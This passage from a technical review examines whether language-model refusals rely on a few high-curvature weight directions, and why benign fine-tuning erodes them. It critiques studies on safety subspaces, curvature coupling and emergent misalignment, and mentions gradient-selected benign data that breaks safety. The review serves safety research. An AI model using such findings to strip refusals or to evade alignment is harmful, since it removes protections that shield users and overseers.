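| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning alike, and so matter for learning in general. The alignment directions beat random ones in every row for both kinds of update, but in four of the five models the advantage is larger for the harmful update. In Llama-2-7B, it is 27 points for the harmful update and 10 for the useful one. The useful figures are noisy because, in accuracy, the gap between alignment and random directions was only one to three points. Even so, part of the alignment update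 could matter more to safety than to mathematics.

The researchers found little sign of a very small safety subspace. When they kept only the top 1% of alignment directions, the harmful update retained between 1% and 13% of its effect. This evidence is weaker than it appears. In a 7-billion-weight model, 1% of each matrix's output directions still covers about 65 million directions in weight space, so the test can't isolate ten steep ones. Also, the directions in which safety training moved the weights farthest may not be the ones to which refusals are most sensitive, because training can move weights a long way in flat directions.

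Ponkshe and colleagues also tried removing harm from an update learned from data that was 20% harmful and 80% mathematics. As they removed more of the alignment directions, harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. Defences that filter out such directions would therefore lose some of what the user wanted the model to learn.

Another test measured how much the main directions of two updates overlap, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). In every model, the harmful update overlapped most with the useful update. If safety had its own subspace, the harmful update should have overlapped most with the alignment update, because it removes what alignment added. The same pattern held in a Llama model that the researchers had trained for safety with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

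The shared starting point could explain much of this overlap. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B repeatedly and compared the 16 strongest directions of each update. The overlap was 0.26 to 0.32 between runs on the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 between runs on different kinds. Random subspaces would overlap by 0.02 to 0.04. Most of the overlap therefore appeared even when the kinds of data differed. In Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments, the useful and harmful updates both started from the safety-trained model, but the alignment update started from the base model.

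Overlap also doesn't show whether two updates push in the same direction or in opposite ones. Altaf trained one model on real preferences and another on the same pairs with half the labels swapped, which left nothing consistent to learn. The two updates overlapped by 0.27, almost the same as two runs on real preferences (0.28). The signed cosine was 0.040 between the real and swapped runs and 0.084 between the two real runs, so an overlap test can miss a real difference in what two models learned.

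Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and mathematical prompts produced activations in broadly the same directions. The activations from two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with those from mathematical prompts. This is consistent with the discovery of a refusal direction. If two sets of activations each span 100 directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is at least 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

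The researchers accept that such directions can control refusals within one model, but they dispute the stronger claim that a stable subspace encodes only safety, even after further training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that refusal directions carry over between fine-tuned versions of the same safety-trained model. This is evidence that the directions are stable, but not that they encode only safety.

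### Ordinary skills are low-dimensional too

Researchers knew that fine-tuning could be low-dimensional before they applied the idea to safety. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, let a model's weights move only within a random subspace of d dimensions:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the pretrained model, z is a list of d adjustable numbers, and P is a fixed random map from those numbers to all the weights. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d for which adjusting only z reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million weights, the intrinsic dimension was 207 for recognising paraphrases and 774 for recognising duplicate questions.

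Intrinsic dimension approximates the number of directions a behavior constrains, which is the quantity the hypothesis concerns. In three-dimensional space, a random line usually misses another line but hits a plane. Likewise, a random 207-dimensional subspace can be expected to meet the set of good solutions only if that set constrains about 207 directions or fewer and leaves the rest free. Measuring the intrinsic dimension of refusals and of a matched skill in the same model would therefore directly compare how many directions each constrains.

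Intrinsic dimension also depends on the model's prior training. Aghajanyan and colleagues tracked six tasks while pretraining a smaller version of RoBERTa, and found that intrinsic dimension fell throughout for all six and was lower for easier tasks. A small safety update could therefore mean that the pretrained model was already close to being able to refuse. *SafeEvo* (2026) relies on a similar idea. It locates a refusal circuit in the model before safety training, then trains only that circuit.

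Altaf compared the shapes of updates learned from different data, using about the same amount of training for the instruction, Wikipedia and code runs. Stable rank is the counterpart of effective rank for an update: the sum of its squared strengths over all directions, divided by the square of the strongest. A simpler measure counts every direction with at least 1% of the strength of the strongest. The results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as shares of the maximum possible rank, were:

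| Training data | Stable rank | Directions above 1% of the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.7% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 9.3% | 97.2% |
| Python code | 9.4% | 97.5% |
| Preferences | 5.3% | 96.6% |
| Preferences, half swapped | 5.5% | 96.7% |
| Wikipedia with words scrambled | 4.2% | 94.1% |
| Random noise, no training | 43.6% | 99.6% |

The same update can look nearly full-rank or highly concentrated, depending on the measure. Instruction training produces an update much like that from training on Wikipedia or code by either measure, and training on real preferences produces one like that from training on preferences with half of them swapped. Scrambled text produced the most concentrated update. None of these datasets consisted only of refusals, so safety training could still be an exception, but a concentrated update alone would not show that it is.

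Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained on refusals alone. Rank-one updates taught three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse about as well as full fine-tuning did, and damaged their reasoning less. Yet full fine-tuning of the 14-billion-weight model on the same data produced updates with stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. A low-rank update was enough, but full fine-tuning didn't produce one, so the rank of an update can reflect the training method more than the behaviour.

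A rank-one update is not very restrictive in a model of that size. Across all the matrices that Xue and Mirzasoleiman updated, it leaves about 2.7 million adjustable numbers, far more than the 207 that were enough for the paraphrase task in RoBERTa-Large. Low-rank updates can also move the weights far. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B farther than full fine-tuning did in most layers.

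Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their result by proposing that safety is low-dimensional and reasoning is high-dimensional. In their simplified linear model, using a higher rank than the new task needs damages the old task by at most about

C × (excess rank) / (dimension of the old task)

where C is the loss from forgetting the old task completely. With an excess rank of 1, the damage is at most 1% of C if the old task has dimension 100, but could reach half of C if it has dimension 2. This fits their finding that LoRA gave a poor trade-off in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the ability to preserve was following simple instructions. But they assumed that reasoning has the higher dimension, and didn't measure it. The model in that test was also much smaller than the others, which could explain the poor trade-off without any difference in dimension.

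## Is the measured curvature of safety higher than that of capabilities?

Guo and colleagues come closest to answering this question, because they measured refusals and a capability with the same method. They report how concentrated the curvature of each behaviour is, but not which has higher curvature. No other published study seems to compare the two directly in a safety-trained language model.

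### A hundred refusals and a hundred science questions

The curvature results appear to come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Guo and colleagues trained one copy further on 10,000 harmful requests paired with refusals written by GPT-4o. As a control, they trained another copy on SciQ, a set of science questions. For each behaviour, they measured curvature at three checkpoints (saved versions of the weights): the starting model, the model after training on that behaviour, and the model after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples.

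At each checkpoint, the researchers computed a separate empirical Fisher matrix for each weight matrix in each layer, using 100 inputs with either refusals or correct science answers as the fixed targets. The results therefore leave out interactions between weight matrices.

One of these matrices, down_proj, carries the output of a layer's MLP (the part that processes each position in the text separately) back into the residual stream. The Fisher matrix for its roughly 59 million weights has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 100 × 100 table of the dot products of every pair of gradients, divided by 100, so there is no need to write out the full matrix.

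The eigenvalues therefore depend on the gradients' directions as well as their lengths. Suppose all 100 gradients have length 1. If they all point the same way, the top eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0. If they are all perpendicular, there are 100 eigenvalues of 0.01. Each example is equally sensitive to weight changes in both cases, but the top eigenvalue is 100 times higher in the first.

### Refusal curvature is more concentrated

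Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the curvature was in the starting model, before their own safety training. The table shows how much of the sum of the 64 largest eigenvalues comes from the largest one and from the largest five.

| Layer | Refusals, top 1 | Science, top 1 | Refusals, top 5 | Science, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0.626 | 0.143 | 0.756 | 0.397 |
| 30 | 0.718 | 0.223 | 0.846 | 0.473 |
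| 31 (last) | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.555 | 0.365 |
| All layers | 0.491 | 0.271 | 0.657 | 0.516 |

They also estimated the rank of each behaviour by counting the eigenvalues whose share of the total exceeded 1/n, and got 8 for refusals and 11 for science. They define n as the dimension of the matrix. If that meant the number of weights, 1/n would be so small that almost every nonzero eigenvalue would count, so n is probably closer to the number of inputs.

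These results support the claim that refusals depend on fewer directions, but a gap of 8 to 11 is small. The method used only 100 gradients, so it can't find more than 100 directions for either behaviour. *Learning Rate Matters (2026)* found that a stable estimate of the Hessian in language-model fine-tuning took about 500 examples.

A single unusual input can also produce high concentration. If 99 perpendicular gradients have length 1 and one has length 10, the top eigenvalue is 61% of the sum of the largest 64. A refusal to which the starting model assigned a very low probability could have this effect.

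The wording of refusals is another possible cause. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied how the first word of the target answer affects the gradients in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. If we list the target first words in a table with one row per example, the table's stable rank is 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I'm", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. More varied openings also made the gradients inside the model less concentrated.

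The same thing happened when Labunets trained the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different refusal openings. With more openings, the activation changes associated with refusal were less concentrated, and erasing a single direction removed fewer refusals. These measurements are of activations, not weights, but they suggest that part of the gap between refusals and science comes from comparing a stock phrase with 100 different answers.

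*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason to expect the gap. When curvature is averaged over many examples, it adds up along directions that all the examples use and is diluted along directions specific to one example. Refusals probably share most of their mechanism, but each science question draws on its own fact. An individual science fact could therefore be just as sharp as a refusal, even though the matrix averaged over science questions has a lower top eigenvalue than the one for refusals.

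### Concentration doesn't tell us which is higher

Guo and colleagues divided the eigenvalues by their total before comparing the two behaviours, which removes the absolute scale. If refusals had a top eigenvalue of 5 out of a total of 10, and science had one of 27 out of 100, the curvature for refusals would be more concentrated even though science would be sharper. Their other results are ratios between checkpoints for the same behaviour, so they don't show which behaviour is sharper either.

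Even the raw eigenvalues would depend heavily on the choice of target answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B the same four harmful prompts with different target answers and measured the gradient for its output matrix, which turns the final activations into word scores. They did not train the model between measurements.

| Target answer | Loss | Gradient length |
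|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 |
| Arbitrary fixed string | 7.09 | 54.37 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 |
| Natural safe answer, written for each prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 |

The empirical Fisher uses squared gradients, so the fixed refusal would have about 64 times the curvature of the natural answer. The true ratio may be closer to 16, because the gradients are averaged over four prompts, and those of the four different natural answers partly cancel. Either way, the arbitrary string gives almost the same result as the fixed refusal, so the high value comes from asking for an improbable fixed string and has little to do with safety.

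### A hundredfold drop after safety training

The top refusal eigenvalues fell roughly 100-fold after the extra safety training, which suggests a flatter region, but rising confidence could explain much of the drop, as in the one-decision model earlier. The 100 refusals also came from the safety training set, which the model had trained on for five passes, so its gradients on them would be small even if its refusals of new requests were still fragile.

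The starting model also makes the drop harder to interpret. It already refused most harmful requests, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 6.2%, so the comparison is between a model that already had some safety training and the same model with more. Part of the drop may reflect only a change in wording. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a closely related model, began half of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information". If GPT-4o's refusals used other phrases, the extra training would have made those phrases more probable, and the empirical Fisher would have fallen even if the model refused the same requests as before.

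Ordinary language training can lower curvature too. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima (2026)* measured the top Hessian eigenvalue of the small, older model GPT-2 while fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. The eigenvalue fell from 1,475 to roughly 500 with AdamW, a standard optimizer, and to 27 with a method designed to find flat regions. Guo and colleagues report no matching figure for science training, so the drop for refusals may not be specific to refusal training.

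After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, the attack success rate was 59.6% with the extra safety training and 75.4% without it. That is a small gain for a measured 100-fold drop in curvature, which would mean that the same worst-case damage takes a step about ten times as long. Either refusals flattened less than the eigenvalues indicate, or fine-tuning moves the weights beyond the region where local curvature predicts damage well.

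### The last layer becomes sharp again

Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning raised the top eigenvalue of the last layer's down_proj matrix 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science, averaged over five repeated estimates. Refusal curvature kept falling in the middle layers. They conclude that benign training makes the last steps of refusal fragile while leaving the science task mostly intact.

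Confidence affects this result in the other direction. In the one-decision model, a drop in refusal probability from 95% to 83% is enough to raise the empirical Fisher 11.2-fold, even if the weights affect the margin as strongly as before. Because benign training removed many refusals but few correct science answers, some gap between 11.2 and 1.2 would appear even if the two behaviours were equally sharp.

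But confidence can't explain the difference between layers, because in the one-decision model a change in confidence multiplies every layer's curvature by the same factor. If the last layer became sharper while the middle layers became flatter, the weights' influence on refusal must have shifted toward the end of the model. The location of the change is therefore better evidence than its size.

The sharpening might still be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues measured curvature only before and after benign fine-tuning, and many refusals had already been lost by the second measurement. Measuring both curvature and refusals every few training steps would show which changed first.

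### Do the late layers decide whether the model refuses?

Guo and colleagues also examined the activations with the logit lens. This method applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the residual stream after a given layer, as if that layer were the last. The result shows roughly which words are most likely to come next, based on the computation up to that layer.

In the safety-trained model, the scores of refusal words overtook those of compliance words in the late layers. After benign fine-tuning, refusal scores still rose, but compliance scores rose earlier and higher. Guo and colleagues infer that the model still recognizes harm and that its late layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal. But the test included no harmless prompts for comparison, so it doesn't show that the remaining refusal score is a response to harm.

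To test for a causal effect, they used activation patching. They ran the same harmful prompt through both models, copied the safety-trained model's residual stream at one layer into the fine-tuned model, and let the fine-tuned model finish its computation. They did this only at the position where the answer begins. The effect of a patch is

(patched margin − original margin) / (safety-trained margin − original margin)

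where the margin is the score for refusing minus the score for complying. If the original margin were −4 and the safety-trained one +6, a patch that raised it to +1 would have an effect of 50%. Patching the last layer restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative.

The 96.9% is weak evidence that the last layer determines the outcome, because a number close to 100% was almost guaranteed. Only the final normalization and the output matrix come after the last layer, so the patched model feeds the safety-trained model's finished state into its own output matrix. If benign training barely changed that matrix, the result must be close to 100% regardless of which layers caused the damage. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure (2026)* leaves the last layer out of its patching experiment for this reason.

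Its results also suggest why patches at earlier layers might do little. The experiment tested whether patching could reverse the effect of learned prefixes that had changed a model's answers to logic problems. At layer 35 of 40, patching only the answer position undid 5% of the change, while patching every position in the prompt undid 80%. Much of the relevant information was still at other positions, where later layers could use it. The effect in Guo and colleagues' experiment could grow toward the last layer for the same reason, even if benign training did most of its damage earlier.

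*Beyond Shallow Alignment (2026)* also found evidence that late layers matter. It patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts in three models, each trained to refuse in three different ways, and the largest effects were in late layers in every case. A more direct test of Guo and colleagues' explanation would be to copy the last layer's weights, rather than its activations, from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one. If refusals returned, the damage would have to be in those weights.

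### One capability is a narrow comparison

Science questions may not be typical of capabilities in general. Merullo and colleagues ranked the components of weight matrices in OLMo-2 7B by their average curvature on ordinary text. They then removed the flattest components from three layers, keeping those that made up 60% of the total curvature. The effect varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
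|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text provided | 93–99% |
| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Mathematics relied on the flat components much more than logical reasoning did, so a study that compared refusals only with mathematics could reach a different conclusion from one that compared them only with logic. SciQ probably belongs with the factual questions, in the middle of the range. Merullo and colleagues didn't include refusals, but their method could place refusals on the same scale as the other tasks.

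### Other measurements cover only one side

Springer and colleagues measured the Fisher matrix for 100 safe answers, after compressing the gradients for each weight matrix to 4,096 random dimensions. The eigenvalues fell off quickly in every layer. Some of this drop was inevitable, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. They didn't make the same measurement for any capability, so their result doesn't show that safety is unusual.

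*Learning Where It Matters (2026)* estimated Hessian eigenvalues after training on human preferences, using only the output matrix. The largest eigenvalue was 149.6 for direct preference optimization (DPO), 158.8 for a related method called SimPO, and 145.1 for the paper's own method. These figures compare training methods, so they don't show whether safety has higher curvature than capabilities.

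For DPO, the most negative Hessian eigenvalue was −143.1, so the loss curved downward in one direction almost as strongly as it curved upward in another. The trained model was therefore not at a minimum, whether sharp or flat. Guo and colleagues' method couldn't detect this because it uses the Fisher matrix, whose eigenvalues can't be negative.

On the capability side, *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning (2025)* describes a cheap way to measure curvature while a model learns to reason. It averages

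(uᵀUh)²

over words that the model itself produced. Here U is a proposed change to the last layer's weights, h is the input to that layer, and u is 1 for the chosen word and 0 for all others, minus the model's predicted probabilities. Because the words come from the model, this estimates the true Fisher curvature rather than the empirical one. Researchers could apply the same formula to refusals, though it covers only one layer and one direction at a time.

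The difficulty of computing curvature doesn't fully explain why direct comparisons are missing. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining (2026)* calls the full set of Hessian eigenvalues infeasible to compute for models with billions of weights, and instead measures how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. In a model with 14 million weights, this substitute closely followed the true top eigenvalue throughout pretraining. Since Granziol and Juarev's method works on very large models, a comparison between refusals and several capabilities should be possible.

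Another option is the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of good solutions shrinks as the allowed loss decreases. If a behaviour constrains d directions and leaves the rest free, the volume of weights with a loss within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^(d/2), and the coefficient is d/2. If d is 10, the coefficient is 5, so halving ε divides the volume by 32.

The coefficient measures how many directions a behaviour constrains, regardless of how steep they are, so it is the same whether those directions have a curvature of 1 or 100. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins (2026)* derives exact values of the coefficient for small networks with quadratic units and uses them to study when a network starts to generalize. There seem to be no published values for refusals in a safety-trained language model. Estimating the coefficient for refusals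 and for a similar skill would test the claim about dimension, but telling which behaviour is sharper would still require measuring curvature separately.

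## Can curvature explain why benign fine-tuning removes refusals?

Steep directions in weight space endanger refusals only if fine-tuning moves the weights along them. Springer and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning can do this even when its first updates point elsewhere, because the curvature of the new task's loss bends the training path toward the directions that refusals depend on. Theirs is the most detailed geometric explanation, but nobody seems to have measured this bending.

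### Why benign updates should miss

A random weight update lies almost entirely outside a small sensitive subspace. If refusals depend on d of the n directions in weight space, on average d/n of the update's squared length lies in those d directions. With d = 10 and n = 7 billion, that is about one part in 700 million.

The Alpaca update that Chen and colleagues measured had a length of 3.14. If its direction had been random, it would have moved the model only about 0.00012 along the ten sensitive directions. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves a model about 80 times as far along those directions, and Qwen2.5-7B kept an average safety score of 90% under that noise.

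Yet one pass of fine-tuning on Alpaca was enough to weaken Llama 2's refusals. If refusals depend on a few steep directions, benign updates must somehow move the weights along them. The gradient of the new task might already have a component in those directions (direct overlap), or it might develop one as the weights move. Springer and colleagues discuss both cases, but their main results are about the second.

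### A push that appears only after the model has moved

A hypothetical model with two weights, s and f, shows how this could happen. Refusals depend steeply on s and not at all on f. Both weights start at 0, and the loss for the new task is

L(s, f) = −f − 0.1sf

The slope along s is −0.1f, which is 0 at the start, so training at first raises only f. Once f has risen, raising s also lowers the loss, so training begins to raise s too. Someone who checked only the first gradient might therefore think that refusals were safe. In a real model, this could happen if weakening refusals helped with the new task only after the model had begun to learn it.

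Springer and colleagues describe training as gradient flow, an idealized version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t is then the sum of the step sizes. If g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss, the weights move by

θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)∇g·g + terms of order t³

The −tg term is motion in a straight line, and the t² term is an acceleration. ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, and its product with g describes how the gradient changes along the path. In the example, with s listed first, g is (0, −1) and ∇g·g is (0.1, 0), so f grows as t and s grows as 0.05t².

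The curvature of the fine-tuning loss moves the weights in directions to which refusals are sensitive. The curvature of the refusal loss then determines how much that movement damages refusals.

### Three conditions

Let F be the Fisher matrix for refusals at the starting weights, and let P be the projection onto its top d eigenvectors. Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts:

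1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The top d eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to almost nothing.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** The new task's gradient has almost no component in the sensitive directions: ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε, where ε is small.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The acceleration does have a component there: ‖F^½ P ∇g·g‖ ≥ γ.

The factor F^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its curvature. If refusals have a curvature of 100 along s, γ in the example is 10 × 0.1 = 1.

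In the proof, the acceleration then moves the model into the sensitive directions by a distance that grows as t², and the refusal loss grows as the square of that distance. The loss therefore grows as t⁴, with a leading term of γ²t⁴/8.

For comparison, suppose a second dataset pushes s directly from the start, with a gradient component of 0.1 and no coupling. Then s moves by 0.1t, and the refusal loss, 50s², grows as t².

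| t | Refusal loss, direct overlap | Refusal loss, coupling only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 32 |

Doubling t multiplies the loss by 4 with direct overlap and by 16 with coupling. Direct overlap does more damage until t = 2, and coupling does more after that.

A real dataset would probably have both an initial overlap with the sensitive direction and an acceleration along it. The acceleration contributes more to the movement once t exceeds 2 × (initial overlap) / (acceleration). With an initial overlap of 0.01 and an acceleration of 0.1, this happens at t = 0.2. The two can also point in opposite directions, and then the acceleration first brings the weights back toward where they started.

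### Does the proof establish the quartic law?

The paper's main text gives the growth as λγ²t⁴, but the proof in its appendix gives γ²t⁴. The proof's version is the consistent one because γ already includes the curvature of the refusal loss. In the two-weight example, the extra λ would make the result 100 times too large. This error changes the predicted size of the damage but not the power of t.

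The error terms are a more serious problem. The error in the quadratic approximation of the refusal loss grows with the cube of the distance the weights have moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, even if most of the movement is harmless, so the error can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ for small t. If the error in the example were as large as t³, the guaranteed loss would be 0.125t⁴ − t³, which is negative until t = 8. The theorem is about small t, so the proof as written doesn't establish quartic growth.

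The gap may be repairable if the initial overlap is exactly zero. The log probabilities of the model's answers would then change only at order t², and the KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of those changes, would be of order t⁴. Acceleration would contribute to the t² change, but so would the nonlinear way the model's outputs respond when the weights move in a straight line. The two effects could reinforce or cancel each other.

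Springer and colleagues respond to two other objections in their appendices. One is that the sensitive directions turn as the weights change. They bound how fast this can happen and describe the corrections as minor. However, one correction is ρt², where ρ reflects how fast the directions turn. The drift, (γ/2)t², also grows as t², so the result holds only if γ is more than twice ρ.

The other objection is that real safety training doesn't reach a perfect optimum. The weaker assumption requires the refusal loss to rise at least as fast as the quadratic formula predicts, apart from a cubic error. That still rules out any remaining slope, because a small step down the slope would lower the loss. If some slope remains, refusals can change in proportion to t from the first step, well before a t⁴ term matters.

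The theorem also doesn't establish how long the short-time approximation lasts, so it can't show that collapse is inevitable in a real training run. The claims in a revised abstract from June 2026 are more cautious than the original's, namely that curvature "can induce" drift and that fixed protection "can fail". An online index lists this revised abstract under the title of what seems to be a different paper, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026).

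### Is collapse fast because it is quartic?

Springer and colleagues use the t⁴ law to explain how quickly refusals collapse. But t⁴ growth starts more slowly than t² growth, so a collapse within the first few steps favours direct overlap unless the coupling is very strong. Springer and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who found that refusals in Llama 2 collapsed within five steps of training on harmful examples, where direct overlap is most likely.

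A delay followed by a sudden collapse doesn't require acceleration either. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a law in which the share of aligned answers changes in direct proportion to the learning rate. The rate of change includes a factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of an aligned answer. This factor is about 25 times larger at p = 0.5 than at p = 0.99, so the same push lowers the refusal rate that much faster once half the refusals are gone. The derivation assumes that the way training examples influence one another stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, so it doesn't need the geometry to change.

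Damage from fine-tuning can shrink as training continues. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models for five passes over tasks such as school mathematics and science questions. Harmfulness generally rose in the first two passes and then fell. In both 8-billion-weight models, it ended close to where it had started.

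This limits what the theorem can predict but doesn't contradict it, because the theorem is about short times. The measurements are also flawed, because the judge rated many meaningless replies as unsafe. These came from models trained to give one-letter or one-word answers, which began to answer harmful requests the same way.

### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested the low-rank condition directly, using the Fisher eigenvalues for 100 safe answers that the previous section described.

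They also prove that if a matrix's outputs and the error signals on safety examples lie in r activation directions, the rank of its Fisher matrix is at most r times its width. For one activation direction and a matrix of width 4,096, this bound allows up to 4,096 sensitive directions in weight space, many more than the few that "low-rank" suggests.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. Most datasets had 100 examples, or about 25 updates per pass at the paper's batch size. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the models' answers to 520 AdvBench requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

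| Training data | Qwen, full | Llama, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
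| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected Alpaca examples come from earlier research that used gradients to find benign data that breaks safety. Under full fine-tuning, they did much more damage to Llama than random Alpaca examples did. Under LoRA, training Llama on summaries or mathematics did not raise its harmfulness score, so the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness is not quite right.

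To predict the damage, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score for each weight matrix:

ΔwᵀFΔw

where Δw is the change that fine-tuning made to the matrix, compressed to 4,096 random dimensions, and F is the Fisher matrix compressed in the same way. This is twice the loss that the quadratic formula predicts.

Under full fine-tuning, the financial and medical datasets had overlap scores similar to the harmful dataset's, and the benign datasets scored much lower. But the benign group includes school mathematics, which raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42. The selected Alpaca examples also didn't stand out clearly from the benign datasets. The score therefore worked better on data containing bad advice, where direct overlap could explain the result, than on the innocent-looking data the theory was meant to explain.

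The score is weak evidence for curvature coupling for two reasons. It isn't adjusted for the length of the update, so a dataset that moves the weights farther in every direction will score higher. It also uses the finished update, which could have reached the sensitive directions along a straight path or a curved one. Because the score requires the finished update, developers can use it as a warning before they test a model's safety, but only after they have trained the model.

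With LoRA, overlap scores did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds strong new directions to the weight matrices, which would make the original Fisher matrix unreliable. They also suggest that LoRA amplifies coupling, so that a first-order score misses some of the damage. That second explanation is hard to accept, because the finished update already includes any movement the acceleration caused, and the score would miss only changes in the Fisher matrix.

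### Do benign gradients start out orthogonal?

Springer and colleagues didn't measure whether the initial gradients were nearly orthogonal to the sensitive directions. The closest independent test is Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

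Nadaf compared the first training step in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with the direction that most raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. The cosine between them was 0.019 for insecure code and 0.023 for ordinary chat data, compared with 0.000003 for a random direction. Both steps were nearly orthogonal to the misalignment direction, but their cosines with it were thousands of times larger than chance.

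Even less overlap than this might be enough. In models that had become misaligned, the cosine for the finished update was about 0.003, five to seven times lower than for the first step on insecure code. If an Alpaca update overlapped that much with one sensitive direction, it would move the model about three times as far along that direction as random noise of 0.003 would. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different models and behaviours, but it shows that direct overlap could do real damage without any effect from curvature.

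Nadaf's first-step measurement also predicted which prompts would shift most later in training, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. The slope was almost the same after 20 steps as after 375. A drift that started near zero and kept accelerating should have changed the slope.

Direct overlap doesn't fully explain the harm either. Chat data overlapped more than insecure code did. In a separate experiment, a mixture of benign data raised the log probability of misaligned answers almost as much as a mixture of bad data did, but only 1% of the benign model's answers were misaligned, compared with 27% for the model trained on the bad mixture.

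Other parts of Nadaf's results support the geometric picture. Within an eight-dimensional subspace of the weights linked to misalignment, the loss rose with the square of the distance moved. Total curvature in this subspace was about seven times that in a random subspace of the same size, and it was concentrated in fewer directions. This fits the low-rank condition, though the comparison was with random directions rather than directions linked to a capability.

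*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) looked for a related drift during training by scoring updates after 10 to 200 steps on a coordinate that is high after training on harmful answers. During benign training, the updates kept growing, but their scores stayed flat or fell in three of the four models and rose only slightly in the fourth.

If the coordinate tracked a t² drift, training for 20 times as long at a constant step size would multiply movement along it by 400, and that movement's share of the total update length by 20. Neither increase appeared. But the coordinate isn't based on a Fisher matrix for refusals, so it could have missed drift in other sensitive directions.

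Other theories also do not rely on acceleration. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples changes unrelated behaviour. The bound covers training with a squared-error loss and depends on first-order overlap. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning pulls models back along a persistent direction set early in training.

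### Coupling could be measured

Springer and colleagues assume that curvature coupling holds, the condition that distinguishes their theory from the alternatives. They call the second-order calculation computationally prohibitive and leave it to future work.

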